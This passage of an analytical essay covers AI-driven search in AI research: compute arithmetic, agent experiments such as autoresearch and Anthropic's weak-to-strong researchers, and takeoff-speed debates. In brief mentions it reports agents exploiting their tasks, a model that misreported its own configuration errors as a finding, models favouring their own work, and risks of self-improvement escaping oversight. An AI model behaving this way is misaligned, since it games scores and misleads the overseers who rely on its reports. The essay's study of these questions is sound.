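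Companies also have a practical reason to want explanations, because a company that only collected high-scoring designs would probably fall behind one that knew why they worked. Byrnes argued that someone who knows a slow black box is sorting a list can replace it with a fast sorting routine. Understanding also helps researchers decide what to try next and see which other problems a discovery might solve, as the theory around 3SUM did.

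This incentive protects human understanding only as long as people choose the next step. ASI-Evolve writes an analysis of every experiment, but it does so for the language model that makes the next proposal. If AI systems can use such notes better than people can, a company could keep improving its models while its staff understood less and less. In chess, a person working with an engine could for some years beat an engine alone, but Carter writes that a human partner added nothing after AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program of 2017. Grandmasters have still learned a great deal from engines and are stronger than any earlier generation, so people can keep learning after they stop contributing. But learning takes time, and a company in a race has little commercial reason to wait.

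Explaining why designs work and predicting where they fail are therefore the levels most at risk. As long as searches write their results as code and save their history, people will usually be able to read any design and trace which earlier designs it came from, even if they have time for only a few. Explanations take longer, because somebody has to form a theory and test it. Without a theory, people can predict failures only by testing a design in conditions that the search didn't cover, as Thompson did with his light bulb, or by using it until something goes wrong. Explaining and predicting both become harder if progress speeds up, because a design may be replaced before anyone has learned its weaknesses.

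## How much of AI research can be handed to such search?

According to one forecast, if AI progress gets stuck on architecture or settings, researchers will turn to a "genetic algorithm"-like approach, with automated researchers running many small experiments in parallel. Search would then do much more than tune a few components of an AI system, so designs that nobody can explain would matter more. This approach would need a lot of computing power. It would also need a way to score every experiment, which much of AI research doesn't have.

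### What 10^26 operations can buy

A chip that performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second while training a model performs 1.2 × 10^17 in five minutes. At that rate, 10^26 operations would be enough for one very large training run or roughly 800 million five-minute experiments on one chip each. Either use would keep 100,000 chips busy for 29 days.

Five minutes on one chip is only enough to train a tiny model, though. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, and a common rule of thumb is to use 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, training a model with *N* parameters takes about 120*N*² operations, so a model ten times larger takes a hundred times as many.

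| Parameters | Training time on one chip | Runs that 10^26 operations buy |
|---|---|---|
| 32 million | 5 minutes | 830 million |
| 1 billion | 3.5 days | 830,000 |
| 10 billion | 11 months | 8,300 |
| 100 billion | 95 years | 83 |
| 910 billion | 7,900 years | 1 |

A company can therefore search blindly through designs for tiny models but not for large ones. Such a search is useful only if what works in a tiny model also works in a large one.

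Increasing the number of tiny models also brings diminishing returns. If results follow a bell curve, the expected best of 800 million is about 6.1 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 4.9 for a million. It makes more sense to spend most of the budget testing the best designs at larger sizes. If a company split its budget equally among the first four rows, it could test 200 million designs as tiny models, the best 200,000 at a billion parameters, the best 2,000 at ten billion, and the best 20 at a hundred billion.

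### When small results carry over

Suppose a design's score in a tiny model correlates at 0.5 with its score at full size, and both follow bell curves. The best of a million designs tested in tiny models should then be 2.4 standard deviations above average at full size, half its lead at the small size. That is as good as the best of 80 designs tested at full size. The million tiny models take about a thousandth of the compute of a single full-size run, so small experiments save a lot of compute even when the correlation is mediocre. But if the correlation is only 0.1, the winner of the million will be less than half a standard deviation above average at full size, slightly worse than the better of two designs tested at full size.

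The correlation can be low because the best settings change with size. For example, the best learning rate in ordinary networks falls as the layers get wider, so a search on narrow networks will pick a rate that is too high for wide ones. In 2022 Greg Yang and colleagues showed how to rescale a network so that the best learning rate stays about the same as it widens. They tuned a 40-million-parameter model and used its settings to train a 6.7-billion-parameter one, which beat the published results for a GPT-3 model of that size. Their method, which came from a mathematical theory of very wide networks, made trial and error on small models much more useful.

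Short experiments also favor designs that learn quickly at first. Suppose that after a five-minute run, one training method has an error of 1.00 and another has 1.05, counting only the error that better training can remove. A search would keep the first. But if each tenfold increase in compute reduces the first method's error by 10% and the second's by 11%, the second overtakes the first after a bit more than four such increases. In a run of 10^26 operations, almost nine tenfold increases over the five-minute run, the rejected method has about 5% less error.

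Researchers can test each design at several small sizes and compare the trends to see whether its advantage is likely to hold at larger sizes, but this takes more compute per design, and the trends may not continue. A related problem arose in the search that found the Lion optimizer, where gains on small models stopped carrying over to larger ones.

### Seven hundred experiments in two days

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described autoresearch, a system that automates small experiments. A coding agent changes the program that trains a small language model, runs it for a few minutes and checks a single score, the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it hasn't seen. According to *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*, the agent keeps the change if the score improves and undoes it if the score gets worse. One chip can run about 12 experiments an hour.

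This is the rule from the row of 100 switches, except that a language model chooses what to flip. Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy left the agent running for two days, during which it ran about 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. He then applied all 20 to a larger but still fairly small model. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that this model had 24 layers instead of 12, and that the time it needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

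An 11% saving is impressive because Karpathy had already tuned the code carefully by hand. The search also used very little compute. If each experiment took five minutes on one chip, all 700 used less than a millionth of 10^26 operations. But only 3% of the experiments helped, and doubling the number of layers is a small step compared with those in the table above. The result doesn't show whether the changes would help a model a thousand times larger.

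When people asked Karpathy how this differed from ordinary automated tuning, he pointed to a second round, which cut the time further, to 1.65 hours. For that round he had changed the agent's instructions, telling it to look at the NanoGPT speedrun, the public contest in which people had developed much of Muon. So part of the second improvement probably came from ideas people had already tested.

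METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, points out that the speedrun is useful for judging agents because it has years of human progress to compare them with. Si and colleagues' search fell far short of the human record. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists a larger automated search on the same contest by the company Prime Intellect, which reported that its agents had beaten its human baseline.

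### Nine agents and one well-specified problem

In April 2026 Anthropic reported on a harder task, the one where its automated alignment researchers kept finding exploits. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had these agents look for ways to train a strong model with only a weaker one as its teacher. The problem stands in for a future in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. It is an open question in alignment research, but Wen and colleagues set it up so that a computer could grade the answers.

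The weak teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion. The student had to judge which of two chat responses people would prefer. Each method's score was the share of the gap it closed,

(*A* − *W*)/(*S* − *W*),

where *A* is the student's accuracy with the method, *W* is the weak teacher's accuracy, and *S* is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on the correct answers. If the teacher gets 60% right and the student could reach 80%, a method that gets it to 75% scores 0.75.

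Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, each in an isolated computing environment, and shared their findings on a forum. After five days and 800 agent-hours, their best method scored 0.97. The work cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because the two researchers only tuned old methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents also had unlimited submissions, which let their best method adapt partly to the test. Still, the gap between the researchers' 0.23 and the agents' 0.97 is large, and the agents succeeded with several approaches that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail.

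People had given each agent its own vague research direction. When Wen and colleagues left these directions out, the agents soon converged on a few ideas, such as having a model train on its own predictions. They progressed more slowly and ended with a lower score. More detailed guidance also hurt. Agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of research steps, and much worse when they had to choose from specific ideas that Claude had written in advance.

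Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' methods on new tasks, with some retuning. The best method also worked for checking mathematical answers and computer code. The second worked for mathematics but failed on code, because it relied on the student's initial judgments, which were much weaker for code.

Wen and colleagues tried one method, which had scored 0.78 in the original experiment, at production scale on Claude Sonnet 4. The method estimates how likely the weak teacher is to be wrong about each example, combines that estimate with the strong model's predictions to correct the labels, trains on the corrected labels, and repeats. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect that they didn't draw out the larger model's predictions well enough, so a better attempt might succeed. They also found that approaches using reinforcement learning mostly failed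 on their small models but might work on more capable ones, so a search that used only small models would discard them.

### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

The problems in these experiments were chosen to suit automation, but OpenAI has estimated how often coding agents complete the ordinary work its researchers give them, most recently in the November edition of its *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the figures don't measure the change in the agents' ability alone.

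Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. The speed of that code is easy to measure, but the code also has to fit into a large system and meet many requirements that no single score covers. AlphaEvolve had a narrower task when it improved similar code at Google, because it changed one rule inside a working program.

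The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, over the previous six months, more than half of successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI's researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, although the company's computing power had also grown a lot.

### Questions without a score

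A low success rate matters much less when a reliable test can catch the failures. If an agent succeeds 46% of the time and its attempts are independent, three attempts have an 84% chance of including a success, and the test will pick it out. Without a test, somebody has to read all three and decide. If a project requires ten such tasks in a row, the chance that an agent completes them all without help is about 1 in 2,400.

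Kirgis and colleagues studied work with no automatic test, as part of a Princeton-led project called CRUX. CRUX gives agents long real-world tasks and analyzes in detail how they go about them (*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, 2026). In what they call a shadow evaluation, Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent and asked the papers' authors to grade what it wrote.

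One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credit, GPU time and full web access.

The graders rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They had no complaint about the engineering. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and ran hundreds of experiments. People intervened to fix a bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for more readable drafts.

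The agents' early hypotheses were similar to those of the original researchers, but the agents dropped them after weak tests. According to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the agent working on personas planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours. It got some encouraging results from the first and stopped exploring after five hours. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Both agents finished with more than half of their model credit unspent, even though the papers still fell below the standard for acceptance in the agents' own reviews.

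Those reviews came from a separate AI agent that saw only the finished paper. Over about 15 rounds it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human graders. The research agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. The reviews listed serious flaws alongside trivial ones, so the research agents gave both similar weight.

A good AI reviewer could supply the score that research of this kind lacks. But both papers were poor, so Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether their reviewer would have recognized a good one. If it would reject every paper, it would give a search no more guidance than the evaluator in the Needle problem does.

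The study covers only two papers. The graders knew that AI had written them and had their own ideas about how to answer the questions. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, they saw nearly all the same failures. Stronger models have come out since then.

The research organization Epoch AI has tested some of those newer models on tasks from its own work, from graphic design to planning research projects. In Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), *We tried to automate Epoch*, the best models met 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for its employees. They did better on clearly defined work, such as data analysis, than on work that needed judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs couldn't produce an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it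 was testing.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models, and none met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, a bias that would make them less reliable evaluators.

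These weaknesses matter less when results can be scored. A search can reuse old ideas productively if it tests enough combinations, and it doesn't have to rely on its first attempt when the next one takes five minutes. People can also turn some open-ended questions into scored ones, as Wen and colleagues did with weak supervision. They expect designing such tests, rather than thinking of ideas and trying them, to become the main bottleneck in alignment research. But somebody still has to decide which questions are worth turning into tests and whether each test measures what matters.

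### Search or engineering?

Most of what AI agents do in AI research today is not search in the sense of generating many variants and keeping the best. In January 2026, most of the output of OpenAI's agents was code for research and infrastructure. By August this coding work had grown further, and the agents were also providing much more technical help and monitoring of training runs. High-level planning remained a minimal share of their output. An agent that diagnoses and repairs a crashed training run usually needs to find only one solution that works.

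Wen and colleagues compared this way of working with evolutionary search. If an idea scores badly because the gradients became huge and training broke down, an evolutionary search that sees only the score may abandon the whole approach. An agent can read the training log, lower the learning rate and try again. Agents that were free to plan their own work also ran quick, small tests of an idea's main assumption before running a full experiment. These observations come from development runs rather than a controlled comparison.

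Agents can still use blind search as a tool. One method that Anthropic's agents invented, which scored 0.93, makes small random changes to the student model's weights. It then moves the weights toward the changes that make the model confident and keep its preference the same when the two responses swap places. An agent chose this blind search for one step of a larger method and could explain what the step was for.

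Overall measures of progress don't separate the two kinds of work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes a November report in which METR estimated that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the share falls below half once growth in computing power for experiments is taken into account. He uses a model in which progress is proportional to

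labor^0.55 × compute^0.45.

In this model, doubling both research labor and compute doubles the rate of progress, but doubling labor alone raises it by only 46%. The result is the same whether the extra labor comes from agents that search or from agents that do ordinary engineering.

How much an agent should think before an experiment depends on the experiment's size. A language model uses about two operations per active parameter for each token it writes. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^17 operations to write a million tokens of reasoning, which is more than a five-minute experiment takes. For an experiment that small, it can be better to skip the reasoning and run the test. For an experiment that trains a 10-billion-parameter model, the same reasoning would add only about one part in 60,000 to the compute, so it would save more compute than it used even if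 it rarely prevented a wasted run.

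## Would search-driven research make takeoff more sudden?

Evolution ran for more than three billion years before it produced an animal that could do science. The human line split from the chimpanzee line perhaps seven million years ago, and for nearly all the time since, our ancestors affected the world little more than other large animals did. Farming is only about 12,000 years old and writing about 5,000.

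Most technologies improve more evenly. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) cites an OpenAI finding that the compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months.

*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* explains that people who expect AI to advance suddenly have often cited human evolution as evidence. If a blind search can achieve little for ages and then produce something that takes over the world, search-driven AI research might do the same. Whether that follows depends on why human abilities rose so fast.

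The answer also depends on what counts as sudden. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be dramatic, because doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown.

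### Yudkowsky on reinvestment

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks how strong this feedback would be. He compares it to a nuclear chain reaction, in which *k* is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if *k* is above 1. For AI, *k* would be how much further improvement each improvement makes possible.

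The delay between rounds matters too. In the first artificial chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The doubling took that long only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. If *k* had been 1.0006 without counting those late neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky first gives the case for *k* below 1. Search spaces are vast and the easy improvements are found first, so the gain might grow only with the logarithm of the work. On that assumption, a million units of work would produce a gain of 13.8, and putting those 13.8 units back into the work would add only about 0.00001 to the gain.

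He replies that human evolution doesn't fit this pattern, because it didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. By the usual dates, each step took very roughly two million years. People also had to keep the brains they were born with, whatever they discovered, while an AI could use its discoveries to improve its algorithms and add hardware. The argument therefore implies much faster growth for AI than for human civilization.

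Yudkowsky calls this account of evolution "incredibly oversimplified". Two steps are little evidence for a curve. Larger brains may also have become more useful over time, which would have strengthened selection for them even as improvements got harder to find.

The point about reinvestment is stronger, and it applies directly to automated research. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini to write its proposals and has made Gemini's training 1% faster. That gain alone implies a *k* far below 1, because such a small speedup hardly improves Gemini's proposals. An explosion would need larger improvements to the model that writes the proposals.

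### Christiano on what evolution selected for

Christiano explains the human jump differently. In a passage quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, he points out that evolution wasn't mainly selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or the ability to build up culture. These abilities did little for a chimpanzee's survival, so there could easily have been simple changes that would have improved them enormously. The traits evolution selects for also change with a species' circumstances. Once our ancestors depended on what they learned from one another, being good at learning became an advantage and could improve quickly.

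AI developers want useful abilities from the start, so Christiano expects weaker versions of a powerful ability to appear and affect the economy before the strong version does.

One can accept, as *Continuing the takeoffs debate* argues, that simple changes made our ancestors better at culture, and still question whether people would overlook similar changes in AI. People sometimes miss simple changes because a search can't find anything outside its search space. For example, results on the uncertainty inequality barely improved until people allowed more terms.

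Automated research selects for capability, so Christiano's argument is mostly a reason to expect gradual progress. The argument is weaker for abilities that no evaluator scores. GPT-3 was trained to predict text, and its ability to pick up a new task from a few examples was a by-product. An ability could also improve quickly when developers change the evaluator. If a company that has always scored its models on hour-long coding tasks starts scoring them on month-long research projects, it may find easy gains that nobody had looked for.

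### Pope on what each generation lost

Pope (2023) notes in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that almost everything an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies, and evolution passes on only small changes in the genome. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second over a 20-year generation, or about 1.2 billion updates for each evolutionary step.

Culture let people pass some of this learning to their children. Pope estimates that even if they passed on only one ten-thousandth of it, culture would have advanced about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. Individual brains could have been improving smoothly all along, and the jump came when culture got around one enormous bottleneck.

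He argues that AI training has no comparable waste. Developers get more from one large training run than from splitting the same compute among millions of tiny ones. Some researchers have tried nested learning, with one learning process inside another, but never with an imbalance nearly as large as evolution's. One well-known method used 10 to 40 times more compute in its inner loop than in its outer loop, and later work got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop's compute.

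Developers train each new model from scratch, but each uses much more compute than the last, so reusing the earlier training would add little. If every model used four times as much compute as the one before, all the earlier models together would have used only a third as much as the newest.

An automated researcher that writes a faster kernel can also share the code with thousands of others in seconds. But the search itself can look more like evolution than the training Pope had in mind. Karpathy's agent trains a small network for a few minutes, and each run passes on only a score and perhaps a change to the code. What a language model works out during a session is also lost afterward unless someone stores it. Better memory could speed up research a good deal, but systems such as ASI-Evolve already keep notes, and nothing suggests that extending this would reveal a hidden 100,000-fold gain.

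Pope still considers a fast takeoff possible. AI systems that do AI research could sharply speed up progress around the time they contribute more than people do. He expects this to be less abrupt than the human jump and easier to manage, because researchers can already experiment with current systems.

The comparison with evolution partly holds. Selection can produce an important ability that was not its target, and progress can speed up sharply when a search starts keeping what it used to discard. But the size of the human jump is a poor guide to AI, because it depended on what evolution was selecting for and how much learning evolution lost, and AI research differs in both respects.

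### Small gains, large finds and better proposers

Many small gains can add up to smooth progress, even if nobody can predict which experiments will work. If a company adopts 100 improvements a year and each raises efficiency by about 1%, efficiency grows 2.7-fold. If the individual gains have a standard deviation of one percentage point, luck typically changes the year's result by only about 10%. AlphaEvolve's savings at Google and the 20 changes that Karpathy's agent found were mostly small gains like these.

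Rare large finds would make progress jumpier, since a single tenfold improvement equals about 230 successive improvements of 1%. Such finds do happen. The best known exponent for matrix multiplication fell by less than 0.01 between 1990 and October 2026, when OpenAI lowered it by 0.12. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which a single technique added after a language model's main training often improved efficiency more than fivefold in a particular area, and occasionally about a hundredfold.

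More searching could make these finds more regular. If a large find comes at random once every five years on average, 82% of years have none. With ten times as many equally good attempts, two would come each year on average, and only 14% of years would have none. Progress would be much faster but steadier from year to year.

Neither pattern keeps accelerating unless the search gets better. Suppose a blind search builds on the best proposal from each round, and the improvements proposed in every round follow the same bell curve. Going from a thousand trials a round to a million then makes progress only about one and a half times as fast. A heavier tail would make the extra trials more useful, but the number of trials would still have to keep growing for progress to keep accelerating.

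Lasting acceleration therefore depends on improving the search itself. Better proposals raise the gain from each round, quicker tests allow more rounds in the same time, and a wider search space provides new improvements once the old ones run out. An AI system that gets better at research can help with all three, whereas random mutation doesn't improve with practice.

### When does progress start to accelerate?

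Eth and Davidson model this feedback in a report published by the research organization Forethought. They imagine AI systems that can do every part of AI research, and hold hardware fixed so that all further progress has to come from software. If progress then gets faster and faster, they call it a *software intelligence explosion*.

Their simplest example starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency doubles and the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows down. If the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers instead, they last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If this second pattern continued forever, the doublings would take 8 months in total and efficiency would become infinite, but physical limits would slow progress before then.

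The general version uses a number *r*, which is how many times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. For software to double once, total effort must therefore grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before, but the workforce has doubled in the meantime, so the time required changes by a factor of

2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1).

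The threshold is *r* = 1, where every doubling takes equally long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month.

| *r* | Change in time from one doubling to the next | Length of the next three doublings, in days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 41, 55, 74 |
| 1 | none | 30, 30, 30 |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 19, 12, 7.6 |

Even with *r* at 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson think this roughly matches the overall pace of AI progress when they wrote, which included gains from better and more plentiful hardware. So change could be very fast even if *r* never crossed the threshold.

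To estimate *r*, researchers compare how quickly software has improved with how quickly research effort has grown. For image recognition, with the number of published authors as a proxy for effort, the central estimate is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. The estimate is 0.8 for computer chess and 1.1 for linear programming. Eth and Davidson then adjust upward for improvements that efficiency measures miss, and their best guess is about 1 to 4. This adjustment relies on judgment and accounts for much of the amount by which their estimate exceeds the threshold.

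Blind search that never builds on its successes would do badly in this model. After 1,000 draws, doubling the number of draws raises the expected best result by only about 0.19 standard deviations. For *r* to reach 1, one standard deviation would have to correspond to more than five doublings, or nearly a 40-fold improvement.

### Compute and training time

The historical estimates of *r* come from years when computing power was growing fast, so they may partly reflect the extra experiments it allowed. If the number of AI researchers doubles while the number of chips stays the same, each researcher gets half as much compute for testing ideas.

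The formula Tadepalli uses, in which labor has an exponent of 0.55, gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If compute is fixed, the threshold for *r* in Forethought's model rises from 1 to 1/0.55, or about 1.8. If *r* is 1.4, as estimated for image recognition, each doubling would take 12% longer than the last.

Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. Researchers can learn a lot from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. AI researchers could also plan experiments more carefully, stop them as soon as the answer is clear, or work on prompts and tools that require little training. But if experiments are informative only when they are close to the size of the best models, they will need more compute as those models grow.

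The shortage of compute hurts blind search most, because blind search uses experiments to learn things that a better proposer could work out beforehand. A real return to blind search would therefore make a software intelligence explosion less likely.

Training time is the other main obstacle. A new generation of models can take months to train, which slows the whole loop, as the late neutrons did in Chicago. If a run takes three months and nobody shortens it, there can be at most four generations a year, whatever *r* is.

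Eth and Davidson expect more efficient training to shorten training runs. An eightfold gain in efficiency would cut a three-month run to 11 days, but a company that uses the gain this way can't also use it to train a larger model. Some improvements don't require waiting for a training run. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, made all its gains without retraining its language model.

### Self-improvement without self-understanding

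Simon Lermen argues that people now use "recursive self-improvement" for something quite different from what Yudkowsky described in 2008, which was an AI that rewrites the algorithm it runs on. Today's systems have no special insight into their own workings. They improve AI much as human researchers do, by selecting data, adjusting settings and building training environments, then checking whether the scores rise.

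An AI system might recognize that its working memory is too small for long research projects without knowing which of its billions of weights to change. It still has to propose a new architecture or training method, train a model and test it, so the limits on compute and training time still apply.

Lermen thinks this makes a very fast takeoff less certain than direct self-editing would, but he still expects progress to be rapid and, by default, to end with people losing control. Automated researchers would also face their own alignment problems. A new model could learn to exploit flaws in a training environment built by a weaker predecessor, and each generation's goals could drift further from the original ones. He warns that better tools for understanding neural networks might eventually make direct self-editing possible.

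An automated researcher can use extensive knowledge of machine learning even if it can't read its own weights, so it should need far fewer trials than evolution did.

### Sudden or surprising?

Progress can be smooth and still very fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. The essay discusses an earlier model by Davidson, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year.

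Steady automation can also make research speed up sharply as it nears completion. Suppose AI does its share of the research instantly and people do the rest. When AI can do half the work, people can complete twice as much research. At 95% they can complete 20 times as much, and at 99% a hundred times. Limited compute would weaken this speedup, and with the exponent of 0.55 the factor of 20 becomes about 5. But the pace of research could still rise steeply while the automated share of the work grew by a few percentage points a year.

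Forecasters can be surprised even when the trend holds. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best AI models would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By early March, METR, where Cotra now works, had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that the forecast already felt much too conservative. In November, METR's highest figure for a public model was 27 hours. METR had changed the tasks by then, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the original forecast may not have been far off.

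Scores can also improve smoothly without anyone understanding all the changes behind them. A company could raise its models' scores by 1% every week with changes found through search, even if its engineers could explain only half of those changes. The steady gains would not show whether any of the unexplained changes would fail in conditions that the tests left out.

### What measurements of pace can show

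The 27-hour figure comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update on *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025, the best models' time horizon was about an hour. METR now estimates that it doubles every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold in a year.

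Growth used to be slower. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, compared with about 110 days now. He noted that there were no very large jumps in progress in 2025, even though companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning.

It is less clear that growth sped up during 2026, when agents were taking on more research. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* already estimated tenfold growth a year, though with an older set of tasks. The post links the faster pace to the expansion of reinforcement learning and predicts that it will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing. If that link is right, much of the speedup came from expanding reinforcement learning rather than from automated research.

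The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. In January, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, with more uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out a bias from METR testing more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

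Time horizons are also weak evidence of how well models do work without a clear answer. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

METR's separate estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed is even less certain. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Mowshowitz points out that most of the acceleration shows up only in models Anthropic hasn't released. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative,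 and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. But a single doubling of pace isn't enough to tell whether it will compound. Handing routine coding to agents could bring a large one-time gain. In Forethought's model with *r* above the threshold, the next doubling would take less time. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, so the next year of data should help to distinguish a one-time gain from compounding acceleration.

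In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's figures for a different measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Loss has fallen over time at Anthropic, as it has at OpenAI. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have contributed most to the recent growth in capabilities, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He wants shared measures of this kind to help companies avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he warns that pretraining loss doesn't measure what models learn from reinforcement learning, including much of their ability to write code and solve science problems.

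Better algorithms can come from a person's insight, an agent's ordinary engineering or a search through thousands of variants. The loss curve would look the same in each case, and so would time horizons. To find the cause, a company would need to record where each adopted change came from, how many alternatives it had tested, and whether anyone had predicted the gain. If the number of failed trials per adopted change kept rising, either the search was becoming blinder or good ideas were getting harder to find. If it fell while the gains stayed as large, the people or agents proposing changes were probably getting better at it.
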